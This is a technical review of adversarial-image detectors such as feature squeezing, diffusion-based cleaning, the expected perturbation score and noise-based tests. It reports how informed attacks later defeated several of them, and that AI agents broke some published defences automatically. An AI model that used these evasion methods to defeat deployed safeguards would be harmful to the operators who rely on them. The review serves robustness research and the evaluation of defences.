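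Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of clean training images exceeded it. This requires no adversarial images, whereas APERT needs them to learn its thresholds. The threshold was 0.0029 on MNIST and 1.14 on CIFAR-10, where it is higher because the filters also change the classifier's probabilities for many clean photographs. The detector flags a CIFAR-10 image only if filtering moves more than 57% of the probability between classes.

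Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of filters and reported the one that detected the tested attacks best, so the results may be slightly optimistic. For CIFAR-10, that combination was five-bit colour, a 2 × 2 median and non-local smoothing. It requires running the classifier four times per image, once on the original and once on each filtered copy.

### Which attacks feature squeezing caught

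The tests used eleven attacks with 100 starting images each, and half of the results were set aside for measuring detection. The table shows detection rates for adversarial images that fooled the classifier. Where there are two figures, the first is for attacks aimed at the next class in the list, and the second is for attacks aimed at the class the classifier rated least likely.

| Attack | L2 size, CIFAR-10 | Detected, CIFAR-10 | Detected, ImageNet |
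|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (FGSM) | 0.86 | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| Basic iterative method (BIM) | 0.37 | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | 0.24 | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.29, 0.36 | 100%, 100% | 91.5%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 0.45, 0.53 | 98.1%, 100% | 97.9%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, fewest pixels | 2.10, 2.53 | 98.1%, 100% | 98.2%, 100% |
| JSMA | 4.95, 5.49 | 83.7%, 88.5% | not tested |

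Overall, the detector caught 84.5% of the adversarial images on CIFAR-10 with 4.9% false alarms, 85.9% on ImageNet with 8.3%, and 98.2% on MNIST with 4.0%. These averages depend on the mix of attacks. Six of the eleven CIFAR-10 attacks were versions of Carlini-Wagner, and the detector missed about four in five of the images made with FGSM.

Each rate also comes from few images. The FGSM rate is 10 out of 48, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, but it is still far below the Carlini-Wagner rates. PERT detected about three quarters of its FGSM images, though on a different classifier and with pixel changes of unknown size.

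Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and BIM images escaped detection because these attacks make larger changes, which simple filters cannot remove. The sizes in the table do not fit this explanation well. BIM's changes were smaller than those of the L-infinity Carlini-Wagner attack, yet the detector caught only 55% of the BIM images and nearly all of the Carlini-Wagner images.

Differences in the scores of the other classes may matter more than closeness to the boundary. Gupte and colleagues found that the correct label usually ranks second after a Carlini-Wagner attack, while FGSM changes many logits at once. Filtering may therefore restore the correct label easily after a Carlini-Wagner attack but leave a wrong one after FGSM. Closeness to the boundary is not an obvious explanation, because Xu and colleagues had tuned the attacks to produce confident wrong labels, and the classifier's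 average confidence was above 95% for both kinds of image.

Allowing fewer false alarms meant detecting fewer adversarial images. When Xu and colleagues set the CIFAR-10 threshold for a 1.28% false alarm rate, the detection rate dropped from 84.5% to 61.9%.

### How attackers got past the filters

In 2017, He and colleagues built an attack for adversaries who know about the detector by adding the L1 distance to the Carlini-Wagner loss. Rounding gives no useful gradient, so the attack restarts from several random points to improve the chance that one result survives rounding. According to Xu and colleagues, the attack succeeded every time against an early version of feature squeezing with a threshold of about 0.31.

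Xu and colleagues then ran the attack on their final MNIST detector, with the threshold of 0.0029. The attack succeeded for 68% of the digits when any wrong label counted as success, and for 24% when the target was the least likely class. It took about 20 seconds per digit, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary attack.

Many of the resulting digits were visibly damaged, and the largest pixel change per image averaged about 0.8. When Xu and colleagues cut the changes back to at most 0.3, the attack's success rate fell to 1% or less. This is a weak test of what an attacker could do within that limit, because the attack had searched without any limit and trimming the changes afterwards can easily make them fail. A fairer test would include the limit in the search.

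Drawing the black-and-white cutoff at random from a normal distribution around 0.5 lowered the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. When the attacker allowed for three possible cutoffs at once, the success rate rose to 46.5%, and the changes to the image were even more visible.

*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later found that existing attacks could readily bypass the combined filters at stronger settings, and that some of the resulting images had very little visible distortion. An attacker may therefore not need to model each filter, since a strong enough change can survive filtering and make the classifier give both versions of the image the same wrong label.

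### Choosing the filter by the image's entropy

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, argued that one filter cannot suit every image. A handwritten digit can lose most of its grey levels and remain readable, but an attacker also has to change it more. A photograph needs gentler rounding. Their detector chooses the filter by measuring the image's entropy,

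H = −Σ fᵢ log₂ fᵢ,

where fᵢ is the share of pixels with the grey level i. An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8. For colour images, the detector averages the entropies of the three colours.

| Entropy | Levels after rounding | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| below 4 | 2 | no |
| 4 to 5 | 4 | no |
| above 5 | 6 | yes |

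The smoothing averages 13 pixels in the shape of a cross. Since this can blur an image too much, the detector makes one version with rounded pixel values and another that is also smoothed, then keeps whichever value is closer to the original for each pixel. It raises an alarm if the classifier gives the resulting image a different label from the original. This method runs the classifier twice and needs no threshold on the probabilities.

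Liang and colleagues tuned the filters on FGSM images and tested them on other images and attacks. The detector caught 95.0% of 21,673 adversarial images with a false alarm rate of 2.13%, but most of these images were MNIST digits. Totaled separately for each dataset, the results give a false alarm rate of about 1% on MNIST and 7% on ImageNet, where a defender would be more likely to need the detector.

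The detector again did better on attacks that make smaller changes. On ImageNet, it caught all of the Carlini-Wagner images and about 95% to 97% of the DeepFool images. It caught 89.6% of FGSM images with a step of 1/255 and 78.9% with a step of 2/255, which is still a small change. On images of digits, raising κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0 to 4, which makes the classifier more confident in the wrong class, lowered detection only from 98.9% to 96.4%.

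Liang and colleagues tested the detector against an attacker who knows about the filter. They changed the Carlini-Wagner search to accept only adversarial images whose label stayed the same after filtering, and this attack evaded the detector for 67.4% of 1,000 MNIST digits. They seem to have checked this condition during the search without adding it to the loss, so an attack that included it in the loss might succeed more often. They did not run this attack on photographs.

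### Generative models as filters

Fixed filters apply the same simple rule to every photograph. A generative model learns what clean images look like from many examples, and can use this to rebuild a suspect one. MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and reconstructs it from them. One of MagNet's detectors compares the classifier's answers before and after reconstruction.

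Xu and colleagues compared MagNet with feature squeezing at equal false alarm rates. MagNet caught more of the successful attacks on MNIST (95.6% against 78.8%) but fewer on CIFAR-10 (50.5% against 61.9%), so its learned filter was not consistently better. The learned filter also gave the attacker a gradient through the whole system, which the rounding in feature squeezing does not.

Defenders now do much of this cleaning with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise in many small steps. The defender first adds enough random noise to the image to mask the adversarial change, then uses the model to remove the noise.

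*NADD* (2026) explains that the amount of noise is hard to choose, because too little leaves some of the adversarial change in place and too much hides what the picture shows. In its illustration, the data form two clusters, around 1 and −1. A point from the first cluster can receive so much noise that the model restores it to the second. With a photograph, the model would produce a convincing picture of the wrong object, possibly causing a false alarm if the original was clean.

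*NADD* and *Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) both clean images without flagging any as adversarial. Pramanick and colleagues found the adversarial changes mostly in fine detail, but they did not simply delete that detail because the classifier also needs it on clean images. Their network rebuilds each picture by combining it with its separated coarse and fine parts. They then retrain the classifier on the rebuilt images, so the method loses the advantage of leaving the classifier unchanged.

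A defender can use a cleaning model as a detector by comparing the classifier's answers before and after cleaning, as with feature squeezing. *MDD* (2025) does this for systems that recognise a speaker's voice. The system scores how well the original recording and a copy cleaned by a diffusion model each match the claimed speaker. *MDD* flags the recording if the two scores differ by more than a threshold set on unattacked recordings.

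*Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) passes clean and adversarial images through a diffusion model and trains a ResNet-50 network to tell the results apart. This method can detect traces of an attack that comparing labels would miss, but the defender needs adversarial images for training, and a new attack may leave different traces.

### Scoring an image at many noise levels

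A diffusion model can also measure how unusual an image is without rebuilding it. To remove noise, the model has to estimate the score, which is the gradient of log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of clean images. The score is a vector that points in the direction in pixel space that would most quickly make the image more typical of the training images. An unusual image tends to have a long score vector, since a small step in that direction would make it much more typical.

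Lengths at a single noise level overlap considerably for clean and adversarial images, and they depend on the level. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, therefore averaged the score over many levels:

1. Make a series of copies of the image with increasing amounts of random noise. The published settings use the first 20 of the diffusion model's 1,000 noise levels on CIFAR-10 and the first 50 on ImageNet.
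2. Let the diffusion model estimate the score of each copy.
3. Average these estimates to get the expected perturbation score, which is a list with one number per pixel value.
4. Compare this list with the lists for a set of clean images, and flag the image if it is too different.

The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of data. For one test image with the list s and n clean images with the lists s₁ to s_n, its square is

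average of k(sᵢ, sⱼ) − 2 × average of k(sᵢ, s) + k(s, s),

where k measures how similar two lists are. The first term is the same for every test image. With the common Gaussian similarity measure the last term always equals 1, so only the middle one matters, and the detector in effect measures how closely the image resembles clean ones on average. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a similarity measure computed by a neural network.

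If clean images followed a normal distribution, a shift of δ along a principal component with variance v would change the score by −δ/v, so the score would reveal even small shifts along low-variance components. In the earlier two-pixel example, the variances were 0.245 and 0.005. A shift of 0.071 changes the score by about 0.29 along the first component and 14 along the second, or 49 times as much. Whitening, which divides by the standard deviation instead of the variance, made the second change seven times as large as the first.

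The added noise limits this magnification. If the noise has a variance of 0.01, the divisors become 0.255 and 0.015, and the ratio falls from 49 to 17. In this simple case, the detector is a refined version of Hendrycks and Gimpel's whitening test, without the near-zero divisors that caused the test's strange results on MNIST. A real diffusion model also learns which details belong together in a photograph.

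Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 500 clean and 500 adversarial images per attack. Most attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the method's AUROC was between 99.9% and 100% for all seven attacks in the main comparison. The ImageNet results below show how much each part of the method contributed.

| Measure, ImageNet | PGD | FGSM, L2 version | BIM, L2 version |
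|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the score at one noise level | 89.7% | 88.3% | 67.6% |
| Length of the averaged score | 99.8% | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| Averaged score compared with clean images | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Averaging alone helped against two of these attacks and hurt against the third. The large gain came from comparing whole lists, which keeps both the direction and the length of the score.

With an AUROC of 100% on 500 clean images, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The attacks were also fairly easy for this detector to catch. Even the Carlini-Wagner attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 and did not search for the smallest possible change, and the detector's performance stayed nearly level only for limits above 2/255. PERT and feature squeezing do best on the smallest changes, so combining either with this detector might help a defender.

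This method doesn't use the classifier, so it can flag adversarial images whichever network they were made to fool. It needs 20 runs of a diffusion model for each CIFAR-10 image and 50 for each ImageNet image, although these can run in one batch.

Zhang and colleagues call two of their attacks adaptive, but these adapt only to the classifier, so none of the attackers knew of the detector. Attackers can also use generative models. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) reports that attacks such as Diff-PGD produce more natural changes, which are harder for existing detectors to find. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) consider the expected perturbation score vulnerable to attackers who know of the defence and use diffusion models.

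Zhou and colleagues instead test a batch of images at once. They compare how widely the classifier's internal values spread, and how those values respond to Gaussian noise, with the same measurements for clean images. At a 5% false alarm rate, the combined test detected every batch of ten PGD images on CIFAR-10. Against an attacker who knew about the test, it detected 81.8% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of 20.

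These batches contained only adversarial images. When 80% of the images in a batch of 50 were clean, the combined test detected 35.0% of the batches, and the spread test alone detected 77.8%. A single altered road sign among thousands of ordinary camera images would be much harder to detect this way, and an alarm would not show which image was altered.

### Clean labels that change more than adversarial ones

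All the detectors that compare labels or probabilities depend on filtering to change the classifier's output more for adversarial images than for clean ones. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, reported the reverse for a small network called EfficientNetB0. Filters changed the labels of many clean images but almost never corrected the label of an adversarial one.

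Mukta and colleagues studied networks for phones, cameras and other small devices. They compared ResNet50 with two smaller networks, EfficientNetB0 and MobileNetV2, which save computation by using depthwise-separable convolutions. These filter each channel of the image separately before mixing the channels. They took 500 images that all three networks labelled correctly, attacked them with FGSM, and applied blurring, JPEG compression, median smoothing, colour-bit reduction, resizing, and a combination of blurring and JPEG compression.

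With the smallest attack step, the best filter restored the correct label for 52.2% of adversarial images on ResNet50, 26.0% on MobileNetV2 and 0.6% on EfficientNetB0. On EfficientNetB0, the same filters lowered accuracy on clean images by 8.2 to 44.8 percentage points. The study gives the average drop as 24.1 points, but its 14 results average 23.1. On average, the filters restored the correct label for only 0.24% of adversarial images.

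Mukta and colleagues concluded that filtering changes few predictions for adversarial images compared with clean ones, and that a detector could use this difference. Their measure cannot show this because they counted an adversarial prediction as changed only if filtering restored the correct label. For clean images, which all started with the correct label, they counted every change. Adversarial predictions may often have changed from one wrong label to another, which the study did not count.

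Another problem with the proposed detector is that it would flag an image when filtering changes the classifier's probabilities by more than a threshold. If adversarial labels really stay the same after filtering, this rule flags clean images and passes adversarial ones. Reversing the rule would not fix the detector. With the 5 × 5 median filter, flagging every image whose label stays the same would catch all the adversarial images, if none of them changed label, but would also flag 55.2% of the clean ones. Mukta and colleagues did not measure a detection rate for either rule.

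The EfficientNetB0 images may have a more basic problem. The study measures how closely the altered images match the originals by their peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for closer matches. On ResNet50, this ratio fell from 51.2 to 20.2 decibels as the attack step grew from 0.001 to 0.1. On EfficientNetB0, it was 4.56 decibels at every step size, which corresponds to a typical error of 59% of the full range from black to white.

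Mukta and colleagues attribute this constant to the network's internal scaling of its input and leave the figure out of their comparison of image quality. But if the network also received wrongly scaled adversarial images, it would have mislabelled nearly all of them, whatever the attack step or filter. In the study, the attack did succeed on at least 99.4% of images at every step size, and no filter helped at any of them. A scaling error would explain these results without any special weakness in the network.

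The result for gentle blurring also suggests an error. At the smallest step, the attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, about an eighth of one grey level. Blurring cannot increase this maximum difference between the clean and adversarial images. Yet after the same blur, EfficientNetB0 labelled 91.8% of the clean images correctly and only 0.2% of the adversarial ones. A very sensitive network could produce this gap, but that would be surprising.

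Earlier results suggest that the architecture alone is not to blame. Xu and colleagues had already tested such filters on a depthwise-separable network, the MobileNet they used as their ImageNet classifier, although Mukta and colleagues write that nobody had. A 2 × 2 median filter restored the correct label for more than 80% of the L2 Carlini-Wagner images and 22% of the FGSM images.

That difference also shows that filters which fail against FGSM, a weak attack, need not do even worse against stronger ones. An attack can count as strong because it finds very small changes, which are the easiest for filters to remove.

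Adversarial images can be more stable than clean ones, as Xing and colleagues found when they added weak noise to PGD images made to attack CLIP. The EfficientNetB0 result is much weaker evidence for the same effect. Repeating the test with correctly scaled images and recording every change in the classifier's probabilities would show whether the effect exists for EfficientNetB0. The filters took less than a millisecond per image, but a detector would also have to run the classifier a second time, which took about 400 milliseconds on the study's processor.

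## Noise-based detectors tested by attackers who know of them

Yadav and colleagues tested PERT and APERT only against attackers who did not know of the detectors and so had no reason to make images that survive noise. Two similar detectors from 2019 reportedly still caught many adversarial images when their designers tested them against informed attackers, but in 2020 other researchers lowered both detection rates to 0%.

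### How noise shifts the class scores

Random noise can weaken a wrong label without changing it. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a detector that measures this weakening. For an image x with the label y, it compares the logit of every other class z with the logit of y:

d(x) = logit of z − logit of y.

This difference is negative because y has the highest logit. The detector then adds random noise n to many copies of the image and computes the average rise,

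g = average of d(x + n) − d(x).

Some classes are easy to confuse, so a rise that is normal for one pair may be suspicious for another. The detector therefore subtracts the pair's average rise on clean images and divides by the standard deviation. It flags the image if the result exceeds the pair's threshold for any class z. The defender sets the thresholds to allow a chosen false alarm rate, such as 1%.

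Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier gives dog a logit of 8 and cat a logit of 5. The cat logit minus the dog logit is −3. With noise, the dog logit averages 6.5 and the cat logit 5.5, so the difference rises by 2, to −1. If noise raises this difference by 0.3 on average for clean pictures of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised rise is (2 − 0.3)/0.5 = 3.4. A detector with a threshold of 3 flags the image. PERT would not flag it if the label stayed "dog" in every noisy copy.

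On CIFAR-10, where the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the detector caught 99.1% of PGD images with 0.2% false alarms. On five ImageNet networks, where the limit was 2/255, it caught at least 99.6% with at most 1.9% false alarms. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, it caught 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner images with 4.8% false alarms.

Roth and colleagues found that adversarial images were farther on average from the nearest decision boundary than clean ones (an L2 distance of 0.37 versus 0.27), so these results did not depend on adversarial images being unusually close to it. Noise raised the probability of the correct class, but usually not enough to make it the highest. A detector that flags an image only when its label changes, as PERT does, would probably miss many of these images.

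Roth and colleagues also designed an attack to survive the detector's noise. It reduced the detection rate from 99.1% to 71.4%, with 4.5% false alarms. More than a quarter of the adversarial images therefore evaded the detector, but the team concluded that even an attacker who knew of the defence could not evade it.

### Stable under noise, yet close to a boundary

An attacker can make an adversarial image keep its wrong label under noise by pushing it deeper into the wrong class. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) added a second condition to catch such images. It relies on two properties of clean photographs that seem to conflict: random noise rarely changes the label, but an attack that follows the gradient can change it in a few steps, because the boundary is close in a few directions. Noise should often change the label of an adversarial image just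 past the boundary, while a gradient attack should need more steps to change the label of one deep inside the wrong class.

For the first condition, the detector adds Gaussian noise n and measures how far the classifier's probabilities p move:

Δ = ‖p(x) − p(x + n)‖₁.

For the second test, the detector attacks the image and counts the steps, K, until the label changes. It does this once targeting a particular wrong class and once allowing any other class. It flags the image if Δ or either count is too high.

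A distant boundary is therefore suspicious here, whereas PERT treats a close one as suspicious. Yadav and colleagues suggested that PERT might improve if it searched for the direction of the boundary instead of using random noise. But a good search would also find the boundary quickly from clean images, so flagging every image with a nearby boundary would cause many false alarms.

When attackers knew only the classifier, Yu and colleagues detected 97.6% of PGD images and 98.1% of Carlini-Wagner images on ImageNet at a 5% false alarm rate, with pixel changes of up to 0.03. They then designed an attack to meet all the detector's conditions, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, which are often visible. The table gives detection rates for the PGD version of this attack at three step sizes, all at a 20% false alarm rate.

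| What the detector checks | Small steps | Medium steps | Large steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability under noise | 58.5% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| Steps to a particular wrong class | 20.5% | 64.9% | 72.4% |
| All conditions together | 49.4% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

As the attack got better at surviving noise, its images moved farther from the boundary and failed the second condition more often. With 20% false alarms, the combined detector always caught at least 49% of them. Flagging images at random would catch 20%, so the detector was clearly useful in this test, but far from reliable. With 10% false alarms, the lowest detection rate was 26.4% on ImageNet and 18.7% on CIFAR-10.

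The detector took about five seconds to check a clean image, mostly because it had to attack the image. Yu and colleagues also advised against using the detector where clean images lack the two properties, as on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for their ImageNet network, and they expected clean CIFAR-10 images to lie farther from the boundary.

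### The re-evaluation in 2020

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen published defences, including these two, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They assumed the attacker knows the classifier's structure and weights and all the necessary details of the defence. For both detectors, they kept the pixel changes within limits the designers had used.

| Detector | Images | Lowest detection rate in the designers' tests | Re-evaluation |
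|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 71.4% | 0% detected, every label wrong |
| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 37.4% | 0% detected, 0% accuracy |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | 49.0% | 0% detected, under 1% accuracy |

Yu and colleagues reported their detector's results at a false alarm rate of 20%. A detection rate of 0% is worse than chance, since both detectors flag some clean images. The adversarial images scored as more ordinary than some of the clean ones on the detectors' own measures.

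Both detectors can be evaded because they look for side effects of standard attacks. Carlini-Wagner images tend to lie abnormally close to the boundary, while PGD images tend to have abnormally high confidence. An adversarial image doesn't need to have either property. Tramèr and colleagues found images with wrong labels that were about as confident, and about as stable under noise, as ordinary clean images. They also found adversarial images that met both of Yu and colleagues' conditions, which isn't surprising because clean images can meet both.

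Using more kinds of noise did not help. Roth and colleagues offered a version of their detector with ten kinds, which needs thousands of noisy copies per image. A preliminary attack reduced its detection rate to 10%, compared with 17% for the version with one kind. Each kind of noise adds a check that a clean image might fail, so the defender has to make each check less strict to limit false alarms.

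The designers had tested their detectors against informed attackers, but with attacks that were too weak. Yu and colleagues' attack combined four goals in one loss function, and such functions are hard to minimise. Their code also left out PGD's sign function, both in the attack and in the detector's search for the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have worked better with the standard search, so a corrected version might be harder to evade, but they did not test one.

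All thirteen defences did much worse than their designers had reported, although nearly all the designers had tried attacks that used knowledge of the defence. The designers of twelve of the defences confirmed the new results.

### Randomising the network instead of the image

An older result is more encouraging for defences that use randomness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested a detector by Feinman and colleagues that uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. The detector runs the image through the network 30 times with different neurons off and measures how much the probabilities vary:

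U = average of ‖p‖₂² − ‖average of p‖₂².

If every run gives the same probabilities, U is 0. If half the runs give (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), the first term is 1 and the second is 0.5, so U is 0.5. The detector flags an image if U exceeds a threshold.

The detector caught 95% of Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know about it. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. A better attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it needed changes about five times as large as usual on CIFAR-10, with an average L2 size of 1.1, which people still could not see. On MNIST, the average size rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which was close to visible.

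This was the only one of the study's ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. An attacker cannot know which neurons will be off, so the image has to fool many versions of the network at once. This made the attack about as hard as fooling a network the attacker has never seen. In 2017 they considered randomness the most promising direction for further work. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) described randomised defences as effective against attackers with limited knowledge but not against fully informed ones.

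### What this implies for PERT and APERT

There appears to be no published test of PERT or APERT against an informed attacker. The results for similar detectors suggest, but do not show, that such an attacker would evade both.

PERT checks only whether the network's label stays the same after noise is added, which resembles the first of Yu and colleagues' two conditions. Used alone on CIFAR-10, that condition caught as few as 1.2% of the images from their informed attack, even at a false-alarm rate of 20%. This figure may not hold for PERT, because the network, the noise and the size of the pixel changes were different. But PERT has no second condition to catch images that lie far inside the wrong class's region. It missed about a quarter of FGSM and PGD images even when attackers were not trying to evade it.

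Adding noise only along the minor components probably does not help the defender. The attacker's image then has to be stable only in those directions, which anyone with the training images can compute.

APERT may even make evasion easier, since it passes an image early when the probabilities barely move. They often barely move when a network is very confident in a wrong label, so APERT might pass such an image after only a few noisy copies.

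Yadav and colleagues note that PERT does well against an attack that had broken a simpler PCA-based defence. The attackers who broke that defence had targeted the defended system, but Yadav and colleagues targeted only the classifier, so their result does not show how well PERT would do against attackers who know of it.

PERT could be harder to evade because Yadav and colleagues probably used an adversarially trained classifier. Tramèr and colleagues thought their attack on Roth and colleagues' detector would probably fail against such a classifier, but left open whether a better attack would succeed. Even if PERT withstood attack, a fair test would have to separate the detector's contribution from the classifier's own resistance. Randomness might also force the attacker to make larger changes, as it did with dropout.

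### Why detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, which may be the underlying reason for the repeated failures.

In the proof, the detector and the classifier form one system that either labels an image or flags it. The system is robust for a clean image x, up to a distance ε, if it labels x correctly and either flags or correctly labels every image within ε of x. From this system, Tramèr builds a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 and never has to flag anything:

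1. Run the system on the incoming image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it flags the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that it does not flag, and use the label of that image.

If an attacker changes x by at most ε/2, the search in step 2 always finds an image, because x is within ε/2 of the altered image and the system does not flag x. The search may find an image other than x, but that image is also within ε/2 of the altered one, so it is within ε of x. Every label the system gives within that distance of x is correct.

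Error-correcting codes work in the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, a receiver can detect up to two errors, because two errors cannot turn one valid message into the other. But it can correct only one, by choosing the closer valid message. The receiver can detect twice as many errors as it can correct, which is why the title includes the word "nearly".

The search in step 2 is infeasible in practice. With ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move up to four levels in either direction, which gives as many as 9³⁰⁷² images. Tramèr accepts this because the construction is meant as a check on claims. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. Adversarially trained networks can already resist attacks on all their CIFAR-10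 training images but do much worse on new images. Nobody has proved that unlimited computing time when classifying an image would not help, so a surprising claim could still be true.

The check is to add the false alarm rate, the missed-detection rate and the classifier's error rate on clean images, then subtract the total from 100%. The result is the accuracy that the detector's claim implies for a classifier at half the distance. Tramèr calculated this figure for 14 detectors and compared it with the accuracy of the best robust classifiers of the time. The table shows four of these detectors that this report has covered.

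| Detector | Images | Limit ε | Accuracy implied at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255, L-infinity | at least 76% | 30% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0, L2 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | 26/255, L-infinity | at least 7% | 5% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255, L-infinity | at least 66% | 79% |

Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier better than any that existed, though none of the detectors' designers had claimed such a breakthrough. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. The check can expose an implausible claim, but passing it is little evidence that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' detector passed, even though Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to 0%.

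Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255, and a separate system with a detector had 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

The check depends on the size of the adversarial changes, which Yadav and colleagues do not report. If they allowed changes of up to 8/255, and their classifier mislabelled 12.7% of clean images, as the adversarially trained network did in Roth and colleagues' tests, PERT's PGD results would imply an accuracy of about 60%. That is below 79%, so the claim would also pass the check.

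### Which attacker to assume

The theorem concerns attackers who can find the worst possible image within the limit on pixel changes. Many real attackers cannot, because they lack access to the model or have never heard of the detector. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) bases the choice of which attacker to test against on the application and the harm someone might cause. A detector that stops only attackers who don't know about it may be worth having if those are the attackers a system faces.

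There is some evidence that real attackers rarely use the attacks that researchers study. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a collaboration between industry and academia that could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients, and sums up its view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot see the gradients of a deployed intrusion detector and that simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed attacks that others had described as real-world cases, and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice and that others would not have achieved what a real attacker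 wanted.

This evidence supports PERT less than it seems to. The two papers on intrusion detection concern network traffic, where an attacker has less freedom than with pixels. And if real attackers rarely use gradients, they rarely use FGSM, PGD, L-BFGS or Carlini-Wagner, the only attacks Yadav and colleagues tested. Their example of a hacker who alters images between a car's camera and its classifier has a similar problem, because someone with that much access could replace the picture of a stop sign with a clean picture of another sign, which PERT would have no reason to flag.

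A better argument for detectors is that they can make attacks harder. Dropout forced attackers to make changes five times as large. A detector can also look for the many similar images that an attacker without access to the model must submit to find one that works. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a detector of this kind on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack designed to get around such detectors still succeeded, but only by adding substantial noise. The paper argues that any other way around the detector would need similarly large changes, but this is harder to establish from a test of one attack.

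Hiding the details of a detector gives limited protection. When Carlini and Wagner attacked one dropout-protected MNIST network, 90% of the resulting images also worked against a second one that the defender had trained on different data. Making the pixel changes 15% larger raised the share to 98%.

Breaking a detector also takes less human expertise than it used to. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that nobody could automate attacks tailored to a defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) reported AI agents that broke 13% to 21% of a set of real published defences without human help, and AI agents have improved greatly since then.

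### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now routinely test new detectors against informed attacks. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses them in its final evaluation, because detectors that seem reliable against unaware attackers often fail against informed ones. *Learning to Verify* (2026) adds that a credible test should also check that the attack stays within its limit and report how often it succeeds, because a weak attack can make a detector look good.

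*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, and tests it more carefully. The test attacks the whole system on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, replaces calculations that would block the gradient, and measures the gradients to check whether they could guide the attack. It also includes an attacker who can only submit images and see the classifier's output.

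The false alarm rates in these tests can be very high. The same paper reports results at rates from 5% to 50%, with an adversarially trained classifier. It lists robust accuracies of 75.09% and 93.20% for two earlier detectors, both at a false alarm rate of 25%. At that rate, a system rejects a quarter of all clean images, which is too many for use in a car.

Zhou and colleagues gave their attacker full access to both the classifier and the detector. The attacker used a form of PGD to try to raise the classifier's loss and lower the detector's score at the same time. This is a stronger test than any that Yadav and colleagues ran. But Zhou and colleagues attacked their own detector, and the 2019 detectors did much better in their designers' tests than in later ones.

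*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and informed attackers break them. Its examples include the failures of 2017 and 2020 and the breaking of seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference. The defences that survive have drawbacks. Adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images and does not carry over well to other kinds of attack. Randomized smoothing can guarantee a label, but typically only for changes smaller than those people fail to notice. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) says progress has been slow even on small adversarial changes, partly because tests were not rigorous enough.
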